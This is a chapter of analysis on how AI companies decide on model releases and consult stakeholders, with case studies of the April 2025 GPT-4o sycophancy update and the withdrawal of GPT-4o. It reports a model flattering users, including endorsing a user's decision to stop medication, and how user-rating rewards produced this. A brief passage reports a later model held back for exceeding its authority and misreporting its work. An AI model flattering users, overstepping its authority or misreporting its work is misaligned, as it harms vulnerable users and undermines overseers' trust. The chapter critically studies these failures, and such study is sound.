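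The quality of a release decision depends partly on whether the company tested for the risks that mattered. A long system card may still include no test of what a new feature does, such as whether a voice tool will imitate a real person. The fair way to check is to list the uses and harms that people could have foreseen and see which were tested. Harms look more foreseeable in hindsight, so the list should rest on evidence from before the release, such as complaints about similar products, published research or warnings from staff.

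It also matters whether and how outsiders checked the evidence. An outside expert who reads the company's report checks its reasoning, one who reruns the company's tests checks its measurements, and one who designs new tests may find problems the company didn't think to look for. If the expert's access was limited to two days with an earlier version, or with one that had different safeguards, the results may not hold for the released model.

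When a release goes ahead despite findings against it, the useful evidence is whether the person who made the decision saw the objection and gave a reason that answers it. Overruling a dissenter is not a fault in itself, since testers can be wrong and somebody will object to almost any release. The public usually learns of internal dissent through a leak or a company's account of a failure, while objections to releases that went well tend to stay private. This makes dissenters look more reliable than they are.

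Forecasts of release failures are hard to check. Suppose a company gives a 4% chance of serious failure to each of 25 releases. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the company will see no failures about 36% of the time, and three or more about 8% of the time. Three failures would be a good reason to doubt its forecasts, but one would not, and no company releases flagship models often enough to test such forecasts quickly. Narrower forecasts are easier to check. For example, a company that predicts how many people will try to jailbreak a feature in its first week can find out by the end of that week whether it understood its users.

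How quickly a company corrects a flawed release depends on how long it takes to recognise the problem and how long it then takes to fix it. The company can prepare for both, so both count in judging the original decision, even though they only show up later. In the example above, if monitoring and a tested way of switching back to the old model had capped the harm at $10 million instead of $50 million, releasing would have been worthwhile up to a 50% chance of a flaw. A company cannot prepare in this way for a model with published weights.

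Finally, people lose benefits when a release is delayed, which discussions of AI risk often leave out. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) argues that AI governance focuses on harms and has few tools for assessing benefits. Its example is the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, which set out six problems for the law to solve. Only one concerned the risk of missing out on benefits to society, and the Commission framed it as a matter of Europe's competitiveness. People who would have gained from an unreleased product are hard to identify and seldom complain. But a developer has its own reasons to exaggerate the harm of delay, so a fair estimate separates what users lose by waiting from what the developer loses if a rival launches first.

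### Four kinds of acceptance

Acceptance can mean that people use a model, comply with the decision to release it, endorse that decision, or believe the company reached it fairly. Someone can easily accept a decision in some of these senses but not others. An office worker may use a model every day because an employer bought it and follow the rules for its use, yet think the developer should never have released it and not know how the developer decided.

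According to *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson et al., 2026), decision analysts working in companies learned that being clear about the best course is different from being committed to it, and that real commitment in a large organisation requires a good deal of participation and resolving conflicts. Like Vroom and Yetton, they were thinking of people who have to carry out a decision. For the users and bystanders of a frontier model, each kind of acceptance needs its own indicator.

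| Kind of acceptance | Indicators | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Usage figures, cancellations | They cover only customers, some of whom stay because the model is the default or because they lack an alternative. The company holds the figures and chooses which to publish. |
| Compliance | Breaches of the rules of use, lawsuits, regulators' acts | Rule-breakers hide. Suing takes money and legal grounds. Regulators act late and only within their powers. |
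| Endorsement | Polls, petitions | Poll answers vary with the wording and may come from people who have never thought about the matter. Petitions count one side only. |
| Belief that the process was fair | Surveys asking people whether they had a proper hearing | Companies tend to ask the people they consulted. Those who like the result are likely to think better of the process. |

Polls also give a mild preference the same weight as a serious injury. If a feature slightly pleases 60% of people and badly harms 2%, a poll will show majority approval. Cohen and Suzor note that a majority may fail to recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group, even when it threatens something everyone values, such as freedom from harassment. Some designers have tried to fix the weighting problem with quadratic voting, which lets people put more votes behind the issues they care about most,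 but Cohen and Suzor observe that this does not restrain a majority that feels strongly and is in the wrong.

Loud protest is a poor measure of how many people object. If 20,000 people sign a petition against a change to a service with 100 million users, that is one user in 5,000, but the count doesn't show whether they are almost everyone who minds or only the few who heard about the petition. Groups that already have a place to gather, such as a fan forum or a professional association, can raise a protest in a day, while people who don't know one another, or don't know that the change affects them, cannot. Responding to loud protest therefore favours organised groups, but dismissing a protest because it comes from a small fraction of users may mean ignoring the only warning the company gets.

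Low usage figures can make a feature seem less important than it is. If 1% of 100 million users open a feature, it has a million users, and some may depend on it. The company may also have caused the low figure by moving the feature to a paid plan, hiding it in a menu or steering people towards a newer product. Average usage doesn't measure how much the feature matters to those who use it. To find that out, a company can ask a random sample of its users, rather than volunteers, what they use the feature for and what they would do without it. The survey would still miss affected people who are not customers, such as someone whose voice another person has copied. They don't appear in the usage figures or the cancellations either.

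When acceptance is measured also matters. Complaints about a change often come within days, while a lawsuit may not be filed for months or years, so an early measurement can make a decision look more or less controversial than it will prove to be.

### Whether participation improves quality

Much of the best evidence on participation comes from environmental decisions in the United States, where public agencies have involved citizens for decades. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) tested the suspicion that involving stakeholders lowers the technical quality of decisions in exchange for political peace. Researchers screened more than 1,800 published case studies and kept 239, most of them about a single place, such as a polluted site or a park. They scored each case study on more than 100 items, with pairs of researchers scoring the same cases until they agreed at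 least two-thirds of the time.

The researchers had enough information to rate the quality of the outcome in 172 cases, and rated 117 of them high. Participants gave the agency information it would otherwise have lacked in 49 of the 58 cases that could be scored on this, and offered innovative ideas in 29 of the 35 that could be scored on that. The more demanding forms of participation did best, with about 81% of negotiations and mediations scoring high, against 69% of advisory committees that sought consensus, 63% of those that did not, and just over half of public meetings.

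Two of the cases show how much the form of participation can matter. At the Lipari Landfill in New Jersey, officials held public meetings with a tightly controlled agenda, and residents, who had little technical help, contributed almost nothing. At Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, a citizens' committee worked with outside consultants for two years on a clean-up plan that the Department of Energy credited with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion.

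Beierle's figures are less impressive than they look, though. The study had no comparison group of similar decisions made without the public. The researchers mostly scored a decision against whatever alternative the case's author or participants had in mind, and they counted any information from the public as an improvement. On cost-effectiveness, the most concrete measure, they could score only 18 cases and rated half of them high. Negotiations also tend to get more time, more money and more committed people than public meetings, so their better results may not come from the format. Many of the participants were also hardly laypeople. In about 85% of the cases with data on this, at least some had substantial technical knowledge.

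*The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's 2008 review of the wider literature, concludes that participation is on average associated with better and more legitimate decisions, but sometimes makes things worse. The panel found no general trade-off between quality and legitimacy. Beierle and Jerry Cayford later analysed Beierle's cases and found that five kinds of success tended to occur together, with a median correlation of 0.46. Some of that correlation may be a halo effect, in which people who enjoyed a process rate everything about it highly.

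The amount of participation seems to matter. Of eight Department of Energy clean-up sites, the two whose advisory boards met for two days every other month scored high on every measure. Four with a similar committee structure that met for three or four hours a month scored a little above the middle, and the two with neither the structure nor the meeting time scored at or near the bottom. This is suggestive, but sites with more motivated citizens may also have held longer meetings.

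Only a few studies have randomly assigned people to processes. One asked participants how much they would pay to plant trees that offset carbon emissions, and had some of them discuss the question in a small group first. Those who did considered more issues and relied less on their prior leanings, but the average amount they offered did not change. Consulting people can thus improve the reasoning behind a decision without changing the decision.

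Participation can also backfire. *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the panel's warning that some agencies have used participation to divert people from dissent into safer activities. The panel thought this was counterproductive in the long run and advised agencies to involve the public only if they meant to use what they heard.

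These findings are likely to help an AI developer less than a park authority. The environmental processes often ran for months or years among people who lived near the site, whereas a frontier company may have only weeks and a public that isn't confined to one area. The evidence supports consulting people with relevant knowledge and giving them technical help and enough time. It offers much weaker support for public meetings or brief polls.

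### Whether participation improves acceptance

In 2003, Joseph Arvai published the clearest experiment on acceptance. He gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator that NASA planned to use in space. Some read that NASA had relied on experts to make the decision, and others that it had relied equally on experts and active public participation. The second group supported the decision more strongly, thought better of the process and were more favourable to similar future missions, although both groups ranked the generator's risks about the same.

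The people in the experiment accepted the decision more readily when told that the public had participated, though none of them had taken part themselves. A false account would presumably have worked as well, at least until someone exposed it. The experiment is therefore a reason for a company to consult the public, and equally a reason to distrust a company's claim that it did. The rise in acceptance is also no evidence of a better decision, because the decision and the facts were the same for both groups.

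People who take part in a decision tend to report greater satisfaction, but their behaviour doesn't always match. The National Research Council panel describes a comparison of eight rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated with the affected parties and six that it made in the usual way. The 152 participants who responded rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 points, including the quality of the scientific analysis. They also thought those rules would stand up better in court, but opponents challenged them there just as often. In another comparison, people involved in managing 20 estuaries under a participatory federal programme reported more trust and fairness than people at 10 estuaries outside it, but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have taken on harder cases, or it may have affected people's reports more than their behaviour.

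Discussion does not reliably bring people's views closer together. In deliberative polls, organisers take a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefings, and let them question experts and talk in small groups. Participants learn a lot and often change their minds, but the groups are as likely to become more polarised as less. A company that consults people in the hope of settling a disagreement may find that they are better informed but still disagree.

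None of these experiments concerned the release of an AI model. NASA's participants also judged a public agency, and people may give less credit to a company that profits from the decision. The results are still useful for deciding what to measure. Satisfaction among those consulted is the easiest effect to produce, so it should count for less than what people outside the process do afterward.

### Questions to put to a release

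Anyone judging a particular release can ask:

1. What did the company know when it decided, and what more could it have found out at a reasonable cost?
2. Did it test for the harms that people could have foreseen, and could outsiders check the results?
3. Who objected beforehand, and how did the company answer them?
4. What did it expect to happen, and what did happen?
5. How long did it take to notice a mistake and to reverse it, and who would have paid for a delay?
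6. Who used the model, complied with the decision, endorsed it or thought the process fair, and whose views do the indicators miss?
7. Which of the five decision processes do the Vroom–Yetton rules prescribe for each group of stakeholders, and which did the company use?

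## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user ratings against expert testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how the company reviewed the update and why it went ahead with the launch. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

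### Four checks before launch

OpenAI's framework for severe harm does not cover making a chatbot more flattering, so any protection had to come from the ordinary review of ChatGPT updates. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones, and ran four kinds of checks on the resulting model.

| Check | What it involved | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
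| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks | Staff who design the model's behaviour talk to it at length | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, with some questions on suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small user trials (A/B tests) | Some users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with other users' | Users liked it and came back more often |

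The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured how often its models made things up or deceived people, though mainly to track progress. A model could therefore pass every formal test and still harm well-meaning users by pleasing them.

### How ratings made the model flatter

Sycophancy is unjustified agreement or praise, such as endorsing a user's plan to please them, whatever its merits. OpenAI shapes how a model responds partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals are used to score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

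An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58. If they carry two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62. So two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight towards agreeable answers would look harmless when tested separately, but together would make the model favour flattery. OpenAI gives no weights in its account, but it reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

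Researchers had described the danger years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that training against a model of human preferences reduced some kinds of sycophancy and increased others, and that the preference model sometimes ranked a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) came closer to OpenAI's case, showing in simulations that optimising a model directly for users' feedback could produce markedly more harmful behaviour. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic.

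### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the user trials preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily return had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, tested HH by hand and disliked it. One member said it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

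The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the people who made the decision. If it did, the company overrode a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than discounting vague unease.

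OpenAI acknowledges that it had to choose between the testers' doubts and the favourable numbers, and that it launched because users in the trial had liked the model. It now says this was the wrong decision. Neither account names the person who made it, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists who authorised the release as an open question.

The decision to launch looks poor even ignoring the outcome. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process did not test for it, even though Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The update was also meant to improve memory and problem-solving, but users could have waited a few weeks for those improvements. How much weight the testers' doubts deserved is harder to judge, because OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that then do well.

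### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes to the way it responds" and did not mention ratings. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Saturday Sam Altman, the chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Other answers were more dangerous, including one cited by Georgetown Law that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

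By Sunday OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases extend well beyond the few days in April, and the count cannot show how many of the crises flattery caused.

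### Clicks and doubts

OpenAI's users contributed to the decision through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. In its description of the trials, OpenAI does not mention telling users what it was deciding. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a kind answer was judging that answer, and had no reason to think about a model that would be equally kind to a person planning to stop taking medication. The company was gathering facts about its users' responses, and these were fairly limited because clicks don't include users' reasons.

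The testers knew what the company was deciding and could explain what bothered them, but the process did not specify how much weight to give their judgment when a trial had succeeded. They were also model designers on OpenAI's staff. Neither account mentions a clinician, or anyone from outside the company, taking part in reviewing this update.

Public complaints eventually led OpenAI to withdraw the update, which its review had not stopped. People posted answers showing that the model praised good and bad ideas alike. These were OpenAI's most vocal users, though, and the trial suggests that many quieter ones enjoyed the new personality. Withdrawing the update went against the average preference that the company had followed in launching it.

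### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Ratings are good evidence when a user can tell immediately whether an answer worked, for example by running code. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings are poor evidence for personal advice, whose effects may take weeks to appear. By then nobody can easily trace a regret back to the answer that led to it, so training relies on immediate ratings, which are plentiful.

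Flattery can also distort the judgment that produces the rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A trial like OpenAI's would have favoured the sycophantic model, and would not have collected ratings from the other person in each conflict.

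The experiment recorded people's intentions right after a single conversation, not what they did later. But OpenAI had its own evidence that heavy use does not always mean people benefit. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use it more, but even then, how often people use the chatbot would be a bad measure of how much it helps them.

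Small trials are also bad at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial of 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average rating even if the new model harmed them all. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and 0.07% of them is 560,000 people.

Disregarding what users like also causes problems. When GPT-5 became the default model in August 2025, some users found it cold because it was less validating. The complaint returned when OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Anderson and colleagues propose letting people choose a mode designed for their long-term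 well-being, in which the model may challenge them but must give reasons, and they can overrule it. This avoids paternalism, but the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to choose that mode.

### What OpenAI changed in its review

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before launch and to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It planned, "in some cases", an alpha phase in which volunteers would try a model before release and give feedback directly. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

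OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later reported tests for sycophancy, in which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for people on the free service and 75% less common for subscribers. OpenAI had also used its sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which counteracts the influence of user ratings. In October 2025, OpenAI reported working with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress, and it added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

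It is less clear whether a bad result on these tests would stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the previous version on mental health and emotional reliance, but OpenAI still released it. The decline was small, the model still beat the August version, and the trials with users were too small to be conclusive. But OpenAI had promised to block launches even on the basis of imperfect measurements, and without a published threshold outsiders cannot tell whether this result should have blocked the launch. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant also did worse on emotional reliance, though OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the difference as not statistically significant and reports no increase in bad answers during user trials. Four weeks later OpenAI replaced it with a version that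 one of its research leads described as better on sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*.

Changes in a model's style could still get past testing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins, which then spread to answers outside that setting. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI investigated after users and staff complained, but found the cause only after several more launches. The habit was harmless, but a reward signal had again changed a model's behaviour in a way that people noticed before tests detected it.

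The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its release comes from September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. Later that month, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried that the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work. It is unclear from this case whether flattery would also stop a release.

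There is less public evidence that OpenAI kept the promises that involved users. Its *Model Release Notes* from May 2025 to August 2026 announce no opt-in alpha phase, though the company may have run one quietly. A voice update in June 2025 came with a list of known limitations, but updates to the chatbot's tone in March and May 2026 did not. Most of the changes were internal, so outsiders can't easily check them. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

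Under the Vroom–Yetton criteria, the quality of the April 2025 decision mattered, and OpenAI lacked information it needed to make it. The problem was also unstructured, because the company had not grasped how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice and so did not know what to ask. It needed users to accept the new personality and could not be sure they would. Users had no stake in raising daily visits, and they disagreed about how warm a chatbot should be. The rules therefore prescribe consulting users as a group, but OpenAI only gathered facts from them and then made the decision itself. The testers shared the company's aims, so the rules allow either consulting them as a group or deciding jointly with them. OpenAI came close to consulting them as a group, but a consultation does not bind the leader, so it would not by itself have stopped the launch.

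## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: users with no say

After the sycophancy episode, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. OpenAI then withdrew it without warning and, after users protested, restored it for paying users within days. Six months later the company withdrew it again, this time with about two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision.

### Gone in a day, back within a week

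OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the company's release notes for that day, which listed GPT-4o and seven other older models for retirement. Users lost access to the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their past conversations reopened in the nearest new equivalent.

OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing between models with names like GPT-4o and o3, a choice that had left many of them on a year-old default. GPT-5 would pick a suitable model for each question. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the reason was simplicity and had nothing to do with cost, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. OpenAI treated organisations more gently, letting Enterprise subscribers keep all the models for the time being. It told developers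 who use its models in their own software through the API that it had no plans to retire the older ones and would warn them if that changed, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

Complaints filled Reddit and X within hours. On 8 August Altman replied that OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for $20-a-month Plus subscribers and would decide how long to keep it based on how much they used it. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Free users did not get it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman admitting that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work "was a mistake".

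### What the protesters wrote

Many of the protesters on X used the hashtag #Keep4o, which gave the movement its name. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, excluding advertisements and duplicates. Two researchers read and coded all 1,482 posts, which came from 381 accounts.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user had a persona called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, which covers people who had built their work around the model. One user, who ran a creative business, described losing it without notice as a huge blow. The 13% figure probably overstates complaints about work, because the coding scheme also counts feeling respected and understood as instrumental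 dependency. Only 3.7% of posts received the productivity code.

Lai then tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private grievances into demands about rights. A program searched each post for words about lost choice, graded from a sudden change ("without warning") to coercion ("forced"). It also searched for language about rights and consent, and about grief and friendship. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, the rate was 51.6%. The language of grief showed no clear difference. Lai's explanation is reactance, people's tendency to push back when somebody takes away a freedom.

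The statistics are weaker than they look. The 51.6% is 16 posts out of 31, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Those 31 coercive posts also account for the whole difference in rights language between posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that did not. Lai's percentages imply that the program found 83 posts mentioning a loss of choice, 23 of which used rights language. Without the 31 coercive posts, the figure is 7 out of 52, or 13%, slightly below the rate among posts that did not mention a loss of choice.

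The choice of search words may have created part of the link. Lai kept the two word lists separate, but one phrase could still count on both sides, because "removed without consent" is an example of coercive wording and "consent" is an example of rights language. The program also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers judged to mention a loss of choice, which left roughly 600 such posts in the comparison group. Lai therefore treats the estimates as lower bounds. That would be right if the missed posts resembled the ones the program caught, but it caught the posts with the bluntest wording, where rights language was most common.

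Ten accounts wrote 28% of the 1,482 posts, so the sample contains far fewer than 1,482 independent opinions. Because the people who wrote them had chosen to use a protest hashtag, the posts cannot show how many ChatGPT users minded losing GPT-4o, or whether a gentler withdrawal would have caused less protest. The movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) nonetheless cites the risk ratio as proof that users deprived of choice are twice as likely to join the resistance, although Lai only compared the wording of posts within it.

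Lai's reading of the posts is more persuasive than the statistics. It shows that the protesters included both people who had lost a working tool and people who had lost a companion, and the same remedy might not satisfy both groups.

### Two weeks' notice

In October 2025, users' questions about GPT-4o swamped a live question-and-answer session with Altman. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that they were told the model was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now.

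Three months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers liked its warmth and wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off it. It added that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now supported creative work better and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

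A petition to keep the model, which began circulating during the first withdrawal, had 21,900 signatures by mid-February (Government Technology, 2026). The movement demanded continued access, publication of the model's weights and a public apology, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate their chatbot through the API, where GPT-4o was still available. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on the planned date.

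### The users' case and the company's

The company's main public argument was that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, and the movement attacked that figure hard. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users; To Vima suggests it could be hundreds of thousands. Most of ChatGPT's users were on the free service and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option, and even they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Two per cent is still a small share, and a company cannot run every old model for ever, but usage figures don't measure how much the model mattered to the people who used it.

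GPT-4o mattered a great deal to some users. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. The movement surveyed 604 users and reports that among those who relied on the model as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed this favourably. Supporters of the model ran the survey, so it can't show how common such benefits were, but it suggests that some users had considered reasons for their attachment.

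OpenAI had another reason, which its announcement left out. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breaks or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, said that GPT-4o featured in most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had compiled. But GPT-4o was the default for more than a year, so it would feature in most cases even if it were no worse than other models.

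OpenAI kept quiet about harm, perhaps because of the lawsuits, and so defended a usage figure when it could have explained a danger. Its silence also kept attached users from arguing about whether a model that steadies one person and feeds another's delusions should stay available, and to whom. The safety argument for withdrawal also has a gap, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers, although people who use it through business software are less likely to confide in it.

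Some critics treated the protest as a symptom, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one who held that it proved how far the model had shaped its users' behaviour. This may be partly right, given the evidence that people rate flattering chatbots highly. But it is an unfair argument against consulting users, because it turns every objection into evidence against the person who makes it. People whose relatives had been harmed wanted the model withdrawn, but they had been barely visible in August, when OpenAI gave in to the protest and restored it.

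### Notice, continued access or a real hearing

OpenAI's notice periods depended heavily on who was losing the model.

| What OpenAI withdrew | From whom | Time from announcement to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | None |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | ChatGPT subscribers | 15 days |
| Chat version of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Developers | Three months |
| GPT-4o in custom chatbots, April 2026 | Business and education customers | About nine weeks |
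| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | ChatGPT subscribers | About a month |
| o3, August 2026 | ChatGPT subscribers | About three months |

In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months' for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance requires less. But in October 2026 it gave three months' notice for the last general versions of GPT-4o. Caswell notes in *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gave more warning of its later withdrawals from ChatGPT, reported in Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June*, than it had of GPT-4o's.

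Longer notice helps people whose work depends on a model, because they can test a replacement and rewrite their prompts while the old one still runs. It does less for people who are attached to the model. In August 2025 some 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3, even though Anthropic had announced the model's retirement about two months before shutting it off. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, contrasts users' fight to recover GPT-4o in August with their despair and mourning after the January announcement. Notice did at least let users say goodbye, which one user in Lai's sample had regretted not doing.

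Legacy access, which kept GPT-4o available as an optional older model, addressed both groups' concerns in August. It uses the company's computing power and leaves any harm in place, so it can hardly last forever. OpenAI set no end date. Altman had tied its length to usage, which users couldn't see, and an assurance he gave in October lasted only three months. A fixed term of, say, a year would have let people plan. Some supporters now want the company to publish the weights instead. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October 2026 proposal for OpenAI to release only the finished model, without its training data or methods. This would end the running costs and satisfy nearly everyone in the movement, but OpenAI would permanently lose control of a model it had found hard to contain.

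Consulting users in August would have taken little effort, and OpenAI would have learned what the protest taught it a day later. By January, consultation would probably not have saved the model, since the company wanted people to stop using it and the movement wanted them to be able to continue. It could still have affected the date, the help available to attached users, and how candid OpenAI was about its reasons. The company did ask its well-being council, a panel of outside experts, how to support people attached to its models, and staff worked on how to word the announcement respectfully. Both efforts concerned how to carry out the withdrawal, and no published account describes OpenAI asking users whether or when it should happen.

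### Comparing the two withdrawals

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, in August with no notice and in February with 15 days'. The different outcomes may not be due to notice, because much else had changed. In August the replacement, GPT-5, was new and partly broken. The component that chose a model for each question had failed for much of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in Altman's words. By February OpenAI had adjusted the personality of GPT-4o's successors twice. The August withdrawal affected everyone on a service with 700 million weekly users, while the February one affected only subscribers who still picked GPT-4o, and those who minded losing it least had already switched to other models. OpenAI also faced lawsuits that made keeping the model riskier. But users also had new reasons to protest in February, because OpenAI had broken its assurances and they knew that protest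 had worked before.

Whether a company reverses a decision is a poor measure of whether people accept it. OpenAI held firm in February either because the protest had become easier to ignore or because the model had become more expensive to keep. The movement was still campaigning eight months later.

For the August 2025 withdrawal, the answers to the Vroom–Yetton questions are the same as in the worked example of a company replacing its default chat model, so the rules prescribe consulting users as a group. OpenAI decided alone. By January 2026 it had watched people use the model for months and could argue that it knew enough. If it also believed that it didn't need acceptance from 0.1% of its users, the rules exclude only a joint decision, so they permit OpenAI's approach of gathering facts and then deciding. However, Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who was attached to the model,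 had warned that removing it could lead to suicides. If a risk of serious harm makes acceptance critical, the rules again prescribe consulting users as a group, which OpenAI did not do.

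## Sora 2 and Grok image editing: people depicted without being asked

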